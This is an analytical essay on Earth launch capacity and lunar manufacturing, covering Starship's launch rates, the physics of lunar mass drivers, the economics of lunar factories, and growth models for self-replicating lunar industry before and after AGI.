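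Reuse may come sooner. *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026) reports that the caught ship could fly again within weeks. Before Flight 14, Musk had thought a first reflight of both stages more likely in early 2027, and the goal for that year was "full reusability with rapid reflight". His recent forecasts have been optimistic by months rather than years. In early August he hoped to catch a ship at the end of that month, but the catch came in mid-November. Flying a ship twice is still far from flying it every day, and what SpaceX finds under the heat shield will be better evidence than the catch of whether daily flights are feasible.

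Musk says that Starship V4 will be 40 percent longer and have nine engines. Any extra payload from it is still only planned.

### New Glenn and the heavy Chinese rockets

Blue Origin designed New Glenn to lift 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit and to land its first stage for reuse. It flew twice in 2025. The Space Review reports that its third flight failed in 2026, while United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket was also out of action after a booster problem in February. These rockets could add a few hundred tonnes a year if they flew monthly, but so far they have added little to the world total.

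Ten Chinese organisations flew 25 types of rocket in 2025, but China has few big ones. The largest in service, the Long March 5 family, lifts about 25 tonnes to low Earth orbit. For its crewed lunar programme, China is developing the Long March 10, designed to lift about 70 tonnes, and a smaller version, the 10A. As of spring 2026, China planned to fly the first complete 10A later that year with an uncrewed capsule, according to *2026 in spaceflight*. The Long March 9, a Starship-sized design, is due in the 2030s.

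China could plausibly build a launch industry as large as SpaceX's, since it has its own internet constellations to launch. Launching them would also take priority over other uses of the rockets.

### From four launches a year to ten thousand

SpaceX launched five Starships in 2025 and four between January and November 2026. US regulators have cleared it for up to 25 launches a year from its Texas base and up to 76 from Launch Complex 37 at Cape Canaveral. With the 44 planned at Kennedy Space Center, the total could reach 145 a year. At 100 tonnes each, they would lift 14,500 tonnes, five times the mass the world launched in 2025.

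These figures are the most the pads may launch, and no rocket programme has gone quickly from four launches a year to 145. The best precedent is SpaceX's own Falcon rockets, which went from 26 launches in 2020 to 165 in 2025, a little over sixfold in five years. The same growth would give Starship about 25 launches in 2031, carrying 2,500 tonnes, roughly what Falcon carries now. That estimate is probably too low, because SpaceX already has the customers, the money and a factory, and each ship that returns saves it from building another. Still, Falcon's record suggests that using the pads' full capacity by 2030 would be extraordinary.

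Musk's targets are far beyond this. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports his prediction that within five years SpaceX will launch more AI computing each year than the total then running on Earth, and that this will take about 10,000 launches a year, or one every 53 minutes. At 100 tonnes each, those launches would carry a million tonnes a year. Reaching that from the 2025 level by early 2031 would take about 8.4 doublings, or one every seven months. Between 2019 and 2025, the mass carried by Falcon rockets doubled every 17 months on average, starting from a much smaller base.

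Musk thinks 20 to 30 ships could manage 10,000 launches a year, though he expects SpaceX to build more. With 20 to 30 ships, each would have to fly between 333 and 500 times a year. A ship that spent 22.5 hours in space per flight, as on Flight 15, could fly at most 389 times a year, even with no time on the ground. Shorter flights would help, but a ship that returns to its launch site has to wait until its orbit passes over the site.

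In August he went further, saying that Starship will raise the yearly total from about 2,500 tonnes to more than a million, and perhaps to 10 million, according to a Russian-language report (Васин, 2026, *Starship позволит выводить на орбиту до 10 млн тонн полезной нагрузки ежегодно*). The report gives the planned payload as over 200 tonnes per flight. At 200 tonnes each, it would take 50,000 flights a year to lift 10 million tonnes, or one every ten and a half minutes, which is five times his own launch target. At the Falcon era's three-year doubling time, the world would reach a million tonnes a year around 2050 and 10 million around 2060.

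The targets are useful because they show what SpaceX is designing its factories and pads for, but they deserve very little weight as forecasts of how much anyone could send to the Moon in the early 2030s. Whether the atmosphere and the launch sites could handle that many flights is a separate question.

Much of the new capacity already has a customer. SpaceX needs Starship for its new Starlink satellites, and in January 2026 it asked for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

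| Level | Launches a year | Tonnes to low Earth orbit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated: all rockets in 2025 | 325 | 2,700–2,900 |
| Demonstrated: Starship's two orbital flights in 2026 | 2 | about 100 |
| Under construction: Starship's pads at their full permitted or planned rate | 145 | 14,500 |
| Target: Musk's 10,000 launches, at 100 to 200 tonnes each | 10,000 | 1–2 million |
| Target: Musk's highest figure, at 200 tonnes each | 50,000 | 10 million |

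### How little has reached the Moon

Tonnage to orbit overstates readiness, because rockets put thousands of tonnes into orbit every year and almost nothing on the Moon. By the end of 2025, 28 spacecraft had made soft landings on the Moon, though a few ended up on their sides. The masses below are approximate and include any propellant left at touchdown.

| Landers | Number | Mass at touchdown (tonnes) |
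|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1969–1972 | 6 | 46 |
| Soviet Luna, 1966–1976 | 8 | 11.5 |
| US Surveyor, 1966–1968 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Chinese Chang'e, 2013–2024 | 4 | 6 |
| India, Japan and US companies, 2023–2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 68 |

Nearly 30 of those 68 tonnes left again when the Apollo astronauts took off. Most of the rest is used landing stages. The heaviest landing, Apollo 17, put down about 8 tonnes, so a Starship with 100 tonnes of cargo would deliver more in one landing than every lander so far combined. Two spacecraft landed on the Moon in 2025, one of which fell over, and their combined mass was about a tonne.

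## Lunar factories and mass drivers: when building off Earth beats launching from it

SpaceX plans to run factories on the Moon, though it has never landed anything there. Robots would make most of each AI satellite from lunar soil, and a mass driver would throw the satellites into space. No other current plan moves so much production off Earth. The satellites could also earn money without shipping cargo back to Earth, because they would send their computing results by radio. Handmer (2026), in *How to build a lunar mass driver*, points out that profitable space businesses sell observations and communication, which also travel by radio.

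### What SpaceX has and has not specified

According to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, Elon Musk first described the lunar factories in February 2026, when SpaceX bought his AI company xAI. They would make Starmind satellites, which carry AI processors. SpaceX wants a million of these in Earth orbit first, and others farther out later.

*‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock-market filings, machines would mine regolith, the loose lunar soil, for aluminium, titanium and silicon. Chips and other materials would come from Earth.

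| Part of the plan | What SpaceX has described | What public accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | AI satellites made mostly from lunar material | Mass and power of each one |
| Local parts | Solar panels and radiators | Their efficiency, and who makes the machines that make them |
| Imports | Chips and other materials | Tonnes per satellite |
| Workforce | Robots | Type and number |
| Launcher | A mass driver | Length, power and the share made on the Moon |
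| First factory | Delivery by Starship | Mass, output and doubling time |

Musk has given no figure more specific than "a lot of tonnage", on a call with investors in August. He also said on that call that lunar industry could scale to 1,000 times Earth's economy "in terms of intelligence launched to space", or perhaps a million times, but neither multiple can be converted into tonnes.

The order of construction is also unclear. In Gerut's account, Starships deliver the mass driver's components, while in the remarks Wall quotes, robots first scale up lunar manufacturing, which makes it possible to build the driver. The choice could change the mass launched from Earth by tens of thousands of tonnes.

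SpaceX warned investors that its lunar plans rely on unproven technologies and may not become commercially viable, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires such warnings, so this one is weak evidence about the plans' chances. The lack of detail in the prospectus is more informative. The prospectus says that a lunar presence will enable "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", but City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* found little detail behind such goals.

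NASA may fund some of the groundwork for a lunar factory. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that SpaceX will compete for $10 billion in NASA contracts to build a lunar base. A base for astronauts needs landing sites and power, which a factory could also use.

### How a mass driver works

A typical mass driver is a long row of magnetic coils that accelerates a payload in a carrier, usually called a bucket. Each coil switches on as the bucket approaches, pulling it forward, and off as it passes. At the end, the bucket releases its payload, brakes and returns for another. The US Navy launches aircraft from carriers with a related system (Sonntag, 2026, *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology*). The Moon suits mass drivers because it has no air and a low escape speed, about 2.4 kilometres per second.

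Gerard O'Neill proposed lunar mass drivers in 1974. The version in Space Studies Institute's *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976* (1976) accelerates buckets to 2,400 metres per second over ten kilometres, at about 29 times Earth's gravity. The buckets then coast for a kilometre while lasers measure their path and magnets correct it. The MIT design in *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* has 75 buckets on the track at once and throws three or four payloads a second. To hit a target about 100 metres wide beyond the Moon, it must keep each payload's sideways speed accurate to a millimetre per second.

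Handmer's design is much larger. A machine-written summary of the post, Auto-Research's *How to build a lunar mass driver*, gives payloads of about 200 kilograms, a launch speed of 1.6 kilometres per second, 1.5 shots a second and a power of 450 megawatts. The yearly throughput of one driver would be

200 kg × 1.5 per second × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 9.5 million tonnes

Auto-Research attributes 10 million tonnes a year to a fleet of "a few dozen" drivers, but a single driver launching 200 kilograms 1.5 times a second would launch about that much. The power figure also fits one driver. Accelerating 200 kilograms to 1.6 kilometres a second takes 256 megajoules, or 384 megawatts at that firing rate, which leaves a reasonable allowance for losses. A few dozen drivers running continuously could launch several hundred million tonnes a year.

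The speed needs a caveat. A circular orbit just above the lunar surface takes 1.68 kilometres per second, so a payload leaving at 1.6 would fall back unless it had a small rocket of its own. Escaping the Moon takes half as much speed again. On a track of length L, the peak power for a payload of mass m is

P = m × v³ / 2L

so raising the speed from 1.6 to 2.4 kilometres per second multiplies the peak power by 3.4. Space Settlement Progress' *The economic benefits of the Variable-Pitch Screw Launch system* uses the same cube rule for cost, because the equipment that delivers short bursts of power is expensive. A longer track reduces the peak.

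Length also determines what the driver can throw.

| Acceleration (Earth's gravity = 1) | Track for 1.6 km/s | Track for 2.4 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 km | 29 km |
| 29 | 4.5 km | 10 km |
| 100 | 1.3 km | 2.9 km |
| 1,000 | 130 m | 290 m |
| 5,000 | 26 m | 59 m |

Auto-Research gives a peak power of 16 gigawatts for Handmer's driver. If all of that went into the payload, the acceleration would be about 5,000 times Earth's gravity. A bag of soil would survive that, but a folded solar array almost certainly would not.

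The Space Studies Institute's *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones* objects to SpaceX's use of the term for this reason. The institute, which funded several of O'Neill's prototypes, says a mass driver is a specific tool, not a catapult for big AI satellites. Its drivers throw a stream of small, identical loads of soil. Space.com columnist Leonard David reports that General Atomics has a concept for somewhat larger loads, with a launch package of 100 kilograms.

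A 100-kilowatt computing satellite could weigh about 2,685 kilograms, so launching it would take 14 shots from Handmer's mass driver, and robots would have to assemble it in space. SpaceX could build a longer track with gentler acceleration for complete satellites, or make the satellites much smaller. Handmer also considers throwing raw rock into lunar orbit and refining it there, where sunlight is plentiful, but that would move most of the factory into space and waste much of the mass the driver launches.

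Nobody has built a mass driver on the Moon, but several kinds could work there. Sonntag rates railguns, which push current through a pair of rails, as the most mature, but the rails erode and need frequent replacement. Coilguns avoid that wear because nothing touches the track. Superconducting coilguns may exceed 90 percent efficiency, but they need extreme cold, and an uncontrolled failure can destroy them.

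### Why cheap rockets make the Moon less urgent

The usual economic argument for lunar factories is that launching from the Moon takes less fuel, but fuel appears to be a small part of the cost of a Starship launch. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates the propellant at about $900,000 a launch, out of a total of $14 million once each stage can fly ten times. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, by contrast told Scientific American that fuel is the most expensive part of a launch (*Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

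Handmer, who works on synthetic fuel at Terraform, doesn't expect a mass driver to save much money either. Handmer calculates that at $500 per kilogram, launch makes up only 5 percent of the cost of deploying an AI satellite, so even free launches from the Moon would save about that much. Most of the money goes into chips, which weigh almost nothing and would come from Earth anyway. The Moon starts to matter when Earth runs out of launch capacity and prices climb, perhaps to the Space Shuttle's $50,000 per kilogram.

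That point may be a long way off. Handmer estimates that one Starship can carry satellites with 15 megawatts of solar power. China made more than a terawatt of solar panels in 2025, and putting that much into orbit every year would take

1,000,000 MW / 15 MW ≈ 67,000 launches

or one every eight minutes. If each pad could launch every hour, seven or eight pads would be enough, with about ten boosters and a few hundred ships. Airlines manage about 100,000 flights a day.

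The result depends on very light satellites. The next table assumes 150 tonnes of cargo per launch.

| Satellites | Watts per kilogram | Megawatts per launch | Launches for 1 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmer's estimate | 100 | 15 | 67,000 |
| A 100-kilowatt satellite of 2,685 kg | 37 | 5.6 | 179,000 |
| Forethought's slow scenario | 24 | 3.7 | 274,000 |

In Forethought's scenario, about 1,095 launches in 2031 carry only 4 gigawatts of computing. With satellites like those, Earth would run out of launch capacity at a quarter of the power Handmer expects.

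Forethought also thinks chip production may become the limit before launch capacity does. Handmer leaves chips out of the calculation. If the world can't make enough processors for a terawatt of satellites a year, a lunar factory isn't needed to build the satellites' panels.

### What would saturate launches from Earth

Fuel is the smallest obstacle to 67,000 Starship launches. Handmer estimates that each launch uses the equivalent of 10,000 barrels of oil, so together they would use less than a week of the world's oil supply. Measured as methane, the fuel is about 2 percent of the natural gas the world burns in a year.

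Liquid oxygen is harder to get. Forethought's figure of 4,500 tonnes of propellant per launch includes about 3,500 tonnes of oxygen, so 67,000 launches a year would need about 235 million tonnes. Auto-Research estimates that supply becomes a constraint at about 2,300 launches a year. Its estimates of the oxygen needed for 67,000 launches range from 15 to 90 times the present US supply, so they are only rough. The raw material is air, and at an assumed 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, the plants that separate the oxygen would draw about 13 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the world's electricity. Companies could build these plants, but it would take years.

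Launch pads are a more immediate limit. An hourly turnaround means 23 or 24 launches a day from one pad. Auto-Research assumes one to three launches a day per pad, which would require 61 to 184 pads. Forethought gives SpaceX's record turnaround as nine days, set with Falcon. At SpaceX's existing Starship sites, permits and plans allow for a total of 145 launches a year.

SpaceX wants to build a spaceport on 125,000 acres of the Louisiana coast, with a first flight in 2029 and eventually thousands of launches a year. Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets* (2026) puts the cost of the full build-out at $100 billion and says it still depends on reusable ships, licences and a coastal review. If "thousands" means 5,000, the world would need about 13 such spaceports for 67,000 launches a year. The booster and ship from each launch also cause sonic booms when they return,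 so finding sites where people will accept the spaceports could be harder than building them.

The upper atmosphere could impose the lowest limit on launches, though nobody can yet put a number on it. Metzger cites estimates that Musk's plan to settle Mars would involve at least seven times the launch rate predicted to cause significant ozone damage. Soot from hydrocarbon fuels could also change how much heat the upper atmosphere absorbs, and as of 2023 nobody had measured this effect for methane. Handmer mentions such concerns only as speculation.

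Burning the methane for 67,000 launches would produce about 150 million tonnes of water vapour a year. If rockets released two-thirds of it above the lower atmosphere, they would add about 100 million tonnes there each year. The Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022 put about 150 million tonnes into the stratosphere, roughly a tenth of what was already there. A terawatt a year could therefore add as much water as two such eruptions every three years. Governments might well restrict launches long before they reached that rate, by capping their number or charging for the damage.

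Building satellites on the Moon would avoid the exhaust from launching them from Earth, but old satellites could still burn up in Earth's atmosphere. Forethought assumes they last five years. If 10 million tonnes of them burned up each year, their mass would be hundreds of times that of the meteoric dust that falls naturally. Satellites in orbits far from Earth would avoid this.

Handmer is probably right that physics allows tens of thousands of launches a year. But regulators could cap launches well below that, in which case the Moon would become useful sooner than Handmer's arithmetic implies.

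### When local production pays for itself

Metzger's 2023 paper on lunar propellant gives a general test for whether to make something on the Moon. Payload can make up a 24 times larger share of a rocket's mass if the rocket leaves the Moon for a high Earth orbit than if it leaves Earth. Making the product on the Moon is the better choice if all the extra costs of working there add up to less than this 24-fold advantage.

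Auto-Research's *When does lunar surface manufacturing become cheaper than Earth launch* quotes the test in this form:

[(x + G) / φ + ω + ξ] × Γ < 1

Every cost is expressed as a multiple of the price of launching the same mass to low Earth orbit. The cost of building the equipment is x, and the cost of taking it to the Moon is G. The production ratio φ is the mass of product the equipment makes over its life, divided by its own mass. The costs of operations and financing per unit of product are ω and ξ, respectively. Γ compares the losses in delivering the product from the Moon with those from low Earth orbit.

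Metzger identifies the most important factors as G, the cost of delivering a machine relative to the basic launch price, and φ, the mass the machine makes relative to its own mass. If G is 11, the machine must make 11 times its own mass to cover its delivery, and more to cover the other costs.

Take a lunar plant that makes solar panels. Suppose that it costs $2,000 per kilogram to build and G is 11, the low end for cargo on Starship. Suppose also that operations and financing add $20 per kilogram of panels and Γ is 1. At Handmer's launch price of $100 per kilogram, x is 20 and ω + ξ is 0.2. The plant then pays if

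(20 + 11) / φ + 0.2 < 1, so φ > 39

The same calculation for other launch prices gives the following.

| Launch price per kg | Production ratio needed |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 11 |
| $1,500 | 12.5 |
| $500 | 16 |
| $100 | 39 |
| $50 | 85 |
| $20 | Never pays |

Cheap rockets make the test harder to pass, because the lunar plant's machinery and operators still cost money. When launches become scarce and expensive, the required ratio falls towards G. Handmer makes the same argument in another form.

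The seed that Metzger and colleagues designed in 2013 would make about 3.3 times its own mass in parts each year. If it lasted ten years, φ would be 33, which is enough at $500 per kilogram but not at $100. NASA's 1980 factory design would make half its own mass a year, so φ over the same ten years would be 5, which is too low at any price in the table.

But those figures are for equipment that never makes more equipment. If NASA's factory spent ten calendar years copying itself, 100 tonnes would become 3,200. If the copies then spent another ten years making products, they would produce 16,000 tonnes, 160 times the original shipment. The wait would raise the financing cost, and this calculation leaves out any parts the copies would need from Earth. Even so, copying itself first could let a factory pass the test easily when it would otherwise fail badly.

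Metzger is most confident about ice, which needs far less processing than a solar panel. One proposed method is to heat icy ground under a tent and collect the vapour. It does about ten times better than the test requires, even for propellant delivered to low Earth orbit. Metzger finds that some earlier studies were pessimistic because they relied on inefficient ways to reach the Moon or did not include a search for equipment with a high enough φ.

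Lunar products can also be worth buying when they cost more than products launched from Earth. In Metzger's example, lunar propellant costs 8 percent more than propellant launched from Earth, and profit margins raise the difference in price to 40 percent. A launch company that earns a 50 percent margin on carrying the mining equipment still gains financially by buying the lunar propellant. It can also use the freed rockets for more valuable cargo, which matters most when launch pads are fully booked.

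### The penalty for sending parts to the Moon and back

The test becomes harsher when the product contains imported parts. If the factory finishes each satellite on the Moon, those parts have to travel down to the surface before they leave again. Of the 2,685-kilogram satellite, 300 kilograms come from Earth, mostly as processor boards. Landing them takes

300 kg × 11 = 3,300 kg in low Earth orbit

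while launching the entire satellite from Earth takes 2,685. The lunar factory would increase the traffic it is supposed to replace. As a rule, the imported share multiplied by the gear ratio has to be less than one. At a gear ratio of 11, that means importing less than 9 percent of each satellite. A more efficient hydrogen lander, with a gear ratio of about 4, would raise the limit to about 24 percent.

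One way around this is to send the panels and radiators from the Moon without the boards and have robots attach the boards in orbit. The other is for the factory to import bare chips and make the rest of each board itself. In Gerut's account of the plan, Earth also sends materials other than chips, and their mass may determine whether the plan saves any launches.

### Dust, darkness, repairs and the first tonnes

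Supporters often stress that the Moon has the right elements. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, told Gerut that it has aluminium and "all sorts of rare minerals". Handmer compares lunar rock to basalt, which also contains nearly every metal. The metals in a tonne of basalt would be worth about $1,300, but it sells as gravel for $20 because separating them takes too much energy. Handmer also notes that it is unclear how long solar panels made by Blue Origin's process would take to generate the energy used to make them.

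Lunar dust would get into all the equipment. Jaret Matthews, who runs the rover company Astrolab, describes it as abrasive, jagged and electrically charged, so that it jumps onto solar arrays and weakens them. Coilguns help a little because their buckets don't rub against the track, but the solar panels would still need cleaning. Machines must also withstand extreme temperature differences, since one side can be far below freezing while another is above the boiling point of water.

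Repairs look like a more serious problem for the driver. At 1.5 shots a second, it would fire about 47 million times a year. If it had 1,000 coils, each with one switch that failed once in a million uses, robots would have to replace about 130 switches a day. The switches would have to be extremely reliable, or very easy to replace and make on the Moon.

Cantrell thinks the two-week lunar night makes nuclear power unavoidable. Handmer's driver alone would need 4,500 reactors of 100 kilowatts each. Fast Company Middle East's *Here’s how Elon Musk’s giant moon cannon would actually work* raises the same objection but estimates that hundreds of small reactors would be needed. A driver can stop at night and lose half its output, but furnaces full of molten rock are harder to switch off. The sunlit ridges near the poles would solve much of this problem, but Sonntag warns that only a few polar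 sites can send cargo directly to low Earth orbit, and others will want those sites for the nearby ice.

Green Launch's *Infrastructure mass on the moon* argues that supporters of mass drivers neglect the mass of the launcher. The company sells a competing kind of launcher, but the objection is fair. The paper cites studies that put the hardware, without its power supply, at 3,130 tonnes in 1977 and 333 tonnes in 1992. Each tonne landed on the Moon requires 11 to 16 tonnes in low Earth orbit, so delivering the hardware would take about 3,700 to 50,000 tonnes in orbit. Solar panels for 450 megawatts would weigh another 6,600 tonnes at 3 kilograms per square metre and 15 percent efficiency, and bringing them from Earth would add 73,000 to 106,000 tonnes to the mass in orbit.

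A driver would make up for this quickly if it were fully used, but never if it sat idle. Even the heaviest version, with its panels, would need about 156,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, and the driver could launch that much in six days. Sonntag makes a similar financial argument, that the main obstacle to mass drivers is the lack of guaranteed demand. SpaceX could be its own customer, but it would still need something to launch.

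Supplying one of Handmer's drivers with 9.5 million tonnes of parts a year would take about 2.9 million tonnes of equipment as productive as the 2013 seed. An industry starting with 100 tonnes would have to double almost 15 times to reach that. Even the 40,000 tonnes of equipment at the end of Metzger and colleagues' full-speed plan would use about 1.4 percent of the driver's capacity. A driver this size makes sense only for a lunar industry that is already very large, which could make most of the track and panels itself. The first factory would need a much smaller launcher, or could use rockets burning lunar propellant until it had enough cargo to justify a driver.

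## Seed mass set against launch capacity

The table below shows how long it would take to launch each of five seeds at three launch rates, after multiplying the seed's mass by the lunar gear ratio of 4. The lowest rate is the roughly 2,900 tonnes that Kadoa counts for 2025, and the highest is about what Elon Musk wants from Starship.

| Seed (tonnes) | Where the figure comes from | Mass in low Earth orbit (tonnes) | At 2,900 tonnes a year | At 29,000 tonnes a year | At 1,000,000 tonnes a year |
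|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Everything landed in Metzger and colleagues' half-speed plan | 48 | 6 days | 15 hours | 25 minutes |
| 100 | NASA's 1980 factory | 400 | 7 weeks | 5 days | 3.5 hours |
| 3,000 | Build-up studies of the 1970s | 12,000 | 4.1 years | 5 months | 4 days |
| 100,000 | Machinery to match the first solar array on Mercury | 400,000 | 138 years | 14 years | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | A starting colony that some people assume after AGI | 4,000,000 | 1,380 years | 138 years | 4 years |

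These times assume that every rocket in the world carries only parts of the seed. If the project got a tenth of the world's launch capacity, they would be ten times longer. Landing the cargo with Starship, at a gear ratio of 11 to 16, would make them about three to four times longer. With a tenth of the capacity and a gear ratio of 16, launching NASA's factory at today's rate would take five and a half years instead of seven weeks.

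Today's rockets could launch the two smallest seeds. Launching the 3,000-tonne seed would be a very large international project, and the two heaviest seeds would require far more launch capacity than exists today.

### What later shipments are worth

Rockets can keep delivering after the seed lands. Suppose that the industry has full closure and grows at a rate g, and that rockets land L tonnes of extra machines on the Moon every year. Its mass then follows

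M(t) = (M₀ + L/g) × e^(gt) − L/g

In the long run the last term is negligible, so the deliveries add as much as an extra L/g tonnes in the original seed would have. Since g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time T, that is

L/g = L × T / 0.693 ≈ 1.44 × L × T

An endless stream of deliveries is therefore equivalent to sending only 1.44 doubling times' worth of cargo at the start. If all of today's lift went to the Moon, it would land about 725 tonnes a year. That stream would be equivalent to a single seed of 1,046 tonnes if the industry doubled every year, but only 87 tonnes if it doubled every month.

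Early deliveries account for most of the value, because each tonne has longer to multiply. Deliveries during the first doubling time provide half of it, and those during the second provide a quarter. All deliveries after the tenth doubling time together provide less than a thousandth of the total.

Equipment that lands earlier has more time to multiply, which is a strong argument against waiting to send more at once. Suppose a launch programme can land 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon each year, starting at the end of the first year, and the industry there doubles in mass yearly. If the programme sends each load when it is ready, the Moon has 700 tonnes of equipment at the end of the third year. If it saves up the loads and lands them all at that point, the Moon has 300 tonnes.

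Waiting to launch a larger seed makes sense in a few cases. A factory may have a minimum size below which it can't work, so sending half of it gains nothing. Launch capacity may also be growing faster than the lunar industry would, so the seed can more than double in the time the industry would have taken to double.

Waiting for a better design can eventually produce much more industry than launching the first seed available. Suppose two seeds have the same mass, but one is ready now and doubles every two years, while the other will be ready in five years and will double every year. The later seed catches up ten years from now and is 32 times as large ten years after that. But some of the knowledge needed to build the better seed might come only from running the worse one.

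### When the imports outweigh the seed

With incomplete closure, some of the later deliveries are no longer optional. Using the closure formula, total imports equal the seed's own mass when the industry has grown by a factor of

M / M₀ = 1 + 1 / (1 − c)

At 96 percent closure, total imports overtake the seed's mass once the industry has grown to 26 times that mass, which takes 4.7 doublings. At 99 percent, the factor is 101, which takes 6.7 doublings. If a 100-tonne seed doubles every year, imports overtake it after about five years at 96 percent closure, when the industry weighs 2,600 tonnes, or about seven years at 99 percent, when it weighs 10,100 tonnes. A heavier seed doesn't delay this, because the factor is the same for every seed mass.

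Rockets also have to keep up with the yearly demand. The next table gives the size at which each launch rate stops supporting yearly doubling.

| Lift to low Earth orbit (tonnes a year) | Landed on the Moon (tonnes a year) | Equivalent one-off seed at full closure (tonnes) | Limit at 96% closure (tonnes) | Limit at 99% closure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 725 | 1,046 | 26,000 | 105,000 |
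| 29,000 | 7,250 | 10,460 | 260,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 361,000 | 9 million | 36 million |

The last two columns are the middle one divided by the imported share. Beyond these sizes, growth is linear.

A very heavy seed can start above its limit. A 100,000-tonne seed with 96 percent closure would need about 2,800 tonnes of imports a year from the day it started work. Delivering them would mean launching 11,000 tonnes a year to low Earth orbit, nearly four times today's world total. For the seed to keep doubling, the rockets that delivered it would have to keep flying to the Moon, and more would have to be added each year.

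### Would Earth's industry multiply first?

Many people who expect rapid growth after AGI would say that today's launch rate is irrelevant, because if robots can build a self-expanding industry on the Moon, they can build one more easily on Earth. By the time anyone wants to launch a million tonnes, Earth's factories could be making enormous numbers of rockets.

In one version of this argument, a commenter in an online discussion of who might control the solar system starts with a colony of a million tonnes. Growing to the mass of Mercury would take about 48 doublings, or four years at one doubling a month. The commenter sets aside the heat problem, suggesting that it may not apply to cold asteroids, and argues that everyone with this technology would already be racing to expand on Earth, because a year's delay could be decisive.

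The original poster replied that monthly doubling might be too slow an estimate, since turning asteroid material into solar collectors could take days to weeks, but added that a scarce input, such as a material for onboard computers or argon for thrusters, might limit the pace instead. The poster also disputed the order of events, arguing that a country behind on Earth could start early in space and overtake the leader there. Another commenter objected that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and compared the gap to the one between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory.

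With full closure and monthly doubling, a 100-tonne seed would grow to a million tonnes in about 13 months. Launching a million-tonne colony would take four years, even at a million tonnes a year. The four-year timetable depends on the same fast doubling, which makes such a large first shipment unnecessary. Earth's launch capacity matters much more if doubling is slow or closure is incomplete, and slow doubling would probably hold back Earth's industry too.

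Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but does not assume that they could then build nearly anything within a couple of years. There is some evidence on how fast Earth's industry could increase launches.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a large gain from AI before robots take over physical work. AI could coach human workers (a factor of about 2), run firms better (about 3), and free office workers for manual jobs (about 2), for a combined factor of roughly 10. If the launch industry got the same gain, it would reach the middle launch rate in the tables without any self-copying factories.

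After full automation, growth would start more slowly than a yearly doubling time suggests. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that machinery and metal production could double within months. But if half of output is saved and construction delays are six months, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Scrapping shops and houses for parts would save a few months at most, since most existing buildings and machines are either already in use or can't help make factories.

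Rocket production could expand sooner than the economy as a whole, because it depends heavily on machinery and metal. This expansion may not require a larger economy at all. Forethought estimates that launch will cost about $93 per kilogram once each stage of Starship can fly ten times. At that price, lifting a million tonnes would cost $93 billion, about 0.3 percent of US GDP.

This suggests that launches are limited by whether Starship can be reused repeatedly, how many pads there are, and how many flights governments allow, rather than by the size of Earth's economy. AGI would help most with reuse and could build pads quickly, but it would not by itself make people accept thousands of sonic booms. Forethought thinks the US limit of 145 Starship launches a year would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital data centres to become a large share of the world's computing.

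Forethought's slow and fast scenarios for launch growth both assume no transformative AI. In the slow one, 18 Starships make about 1,095 flights in 2031. At 150 tonnes per flight, they would carry 164,000 tonnes, 57 times the 2025 total, so launch capacity doubles about once a year even in this scenario. In the fast one, at least 48 ships make more than 10,000 flights in 2028. A commenter on Forethought's article considered this very fast even if nothing went wrong, and pointed out that Blue Origin's loss of its only launch pad was expected to set the company back a year. SpaceX has yet to fly a Starship upper stage twice, so the fast scenario now looks very unlikely without a lot of help from AI.

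It is also unclear whether anyone would wait for Earth to grow first. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or 10 to 13 doublings. If the first two doublings take as long as Binder calculates and the rest take 1.2 years each, ten doublings would take about 16 years. In that time, a 100-tonne lunar seed with full closure that doubled every year would grow to 6.5 million tonnes.

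Rivalry could push countries to start even earlier. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and treats whether the race for space resources is winner-takes-all as a key uncertainty. If it is, waiting would be dangerous. If the industry's mass doubles every year, a rival starting five years after a country that launched a 100-tonne seed would need a seed of 3,200 tonnes, 32 times as heavy, to match it.

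### With and without growing launch capacity

Suppose that a 100-tonne seed already on the Moon could double its mass every year, and that rockets can land another 100 tonnes in the first year. Landing that much requires putting 400 tonnes into low Earth orbit, about a seventh of what rockets now launch there in a year. The rockets first carry the parts that the lunar industry cannot make, then fill any remaining space with complete machines. The table shows how long the industry takes to reach a million tonnes.

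| Closure | Deliveries stay the same | Deliveries double every three years | Deliveries double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 403 years | 20 years | 10.0 years |
| 99% | 105 years | 14 years | 9.9 years |
| 100% | 12 years | 11.6 years | 9.8 years |

The timetable depends almost entirely on closure if launch capacity stays constant, but hardly at all if capacity doubles every year, because deliveries then always stay ahead of the demand for parts. The middle column, which uses the Falcon-era doubling time, is closer to the right-hand column than to the left, so moderate growth in launches would remove much of the penalty for incomplete closure, at least up to a million tonnes.

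In the right-hand column, rockets would be landing about 100,000 tonnes a year on the Moon after ten years, which requires putting 410,000 tonnes a year into low Earth orbit. If that were still a seventh of the mass launched worldwide, the total would be about 3 million tonnes a year, a thousand times as much as in 2025.

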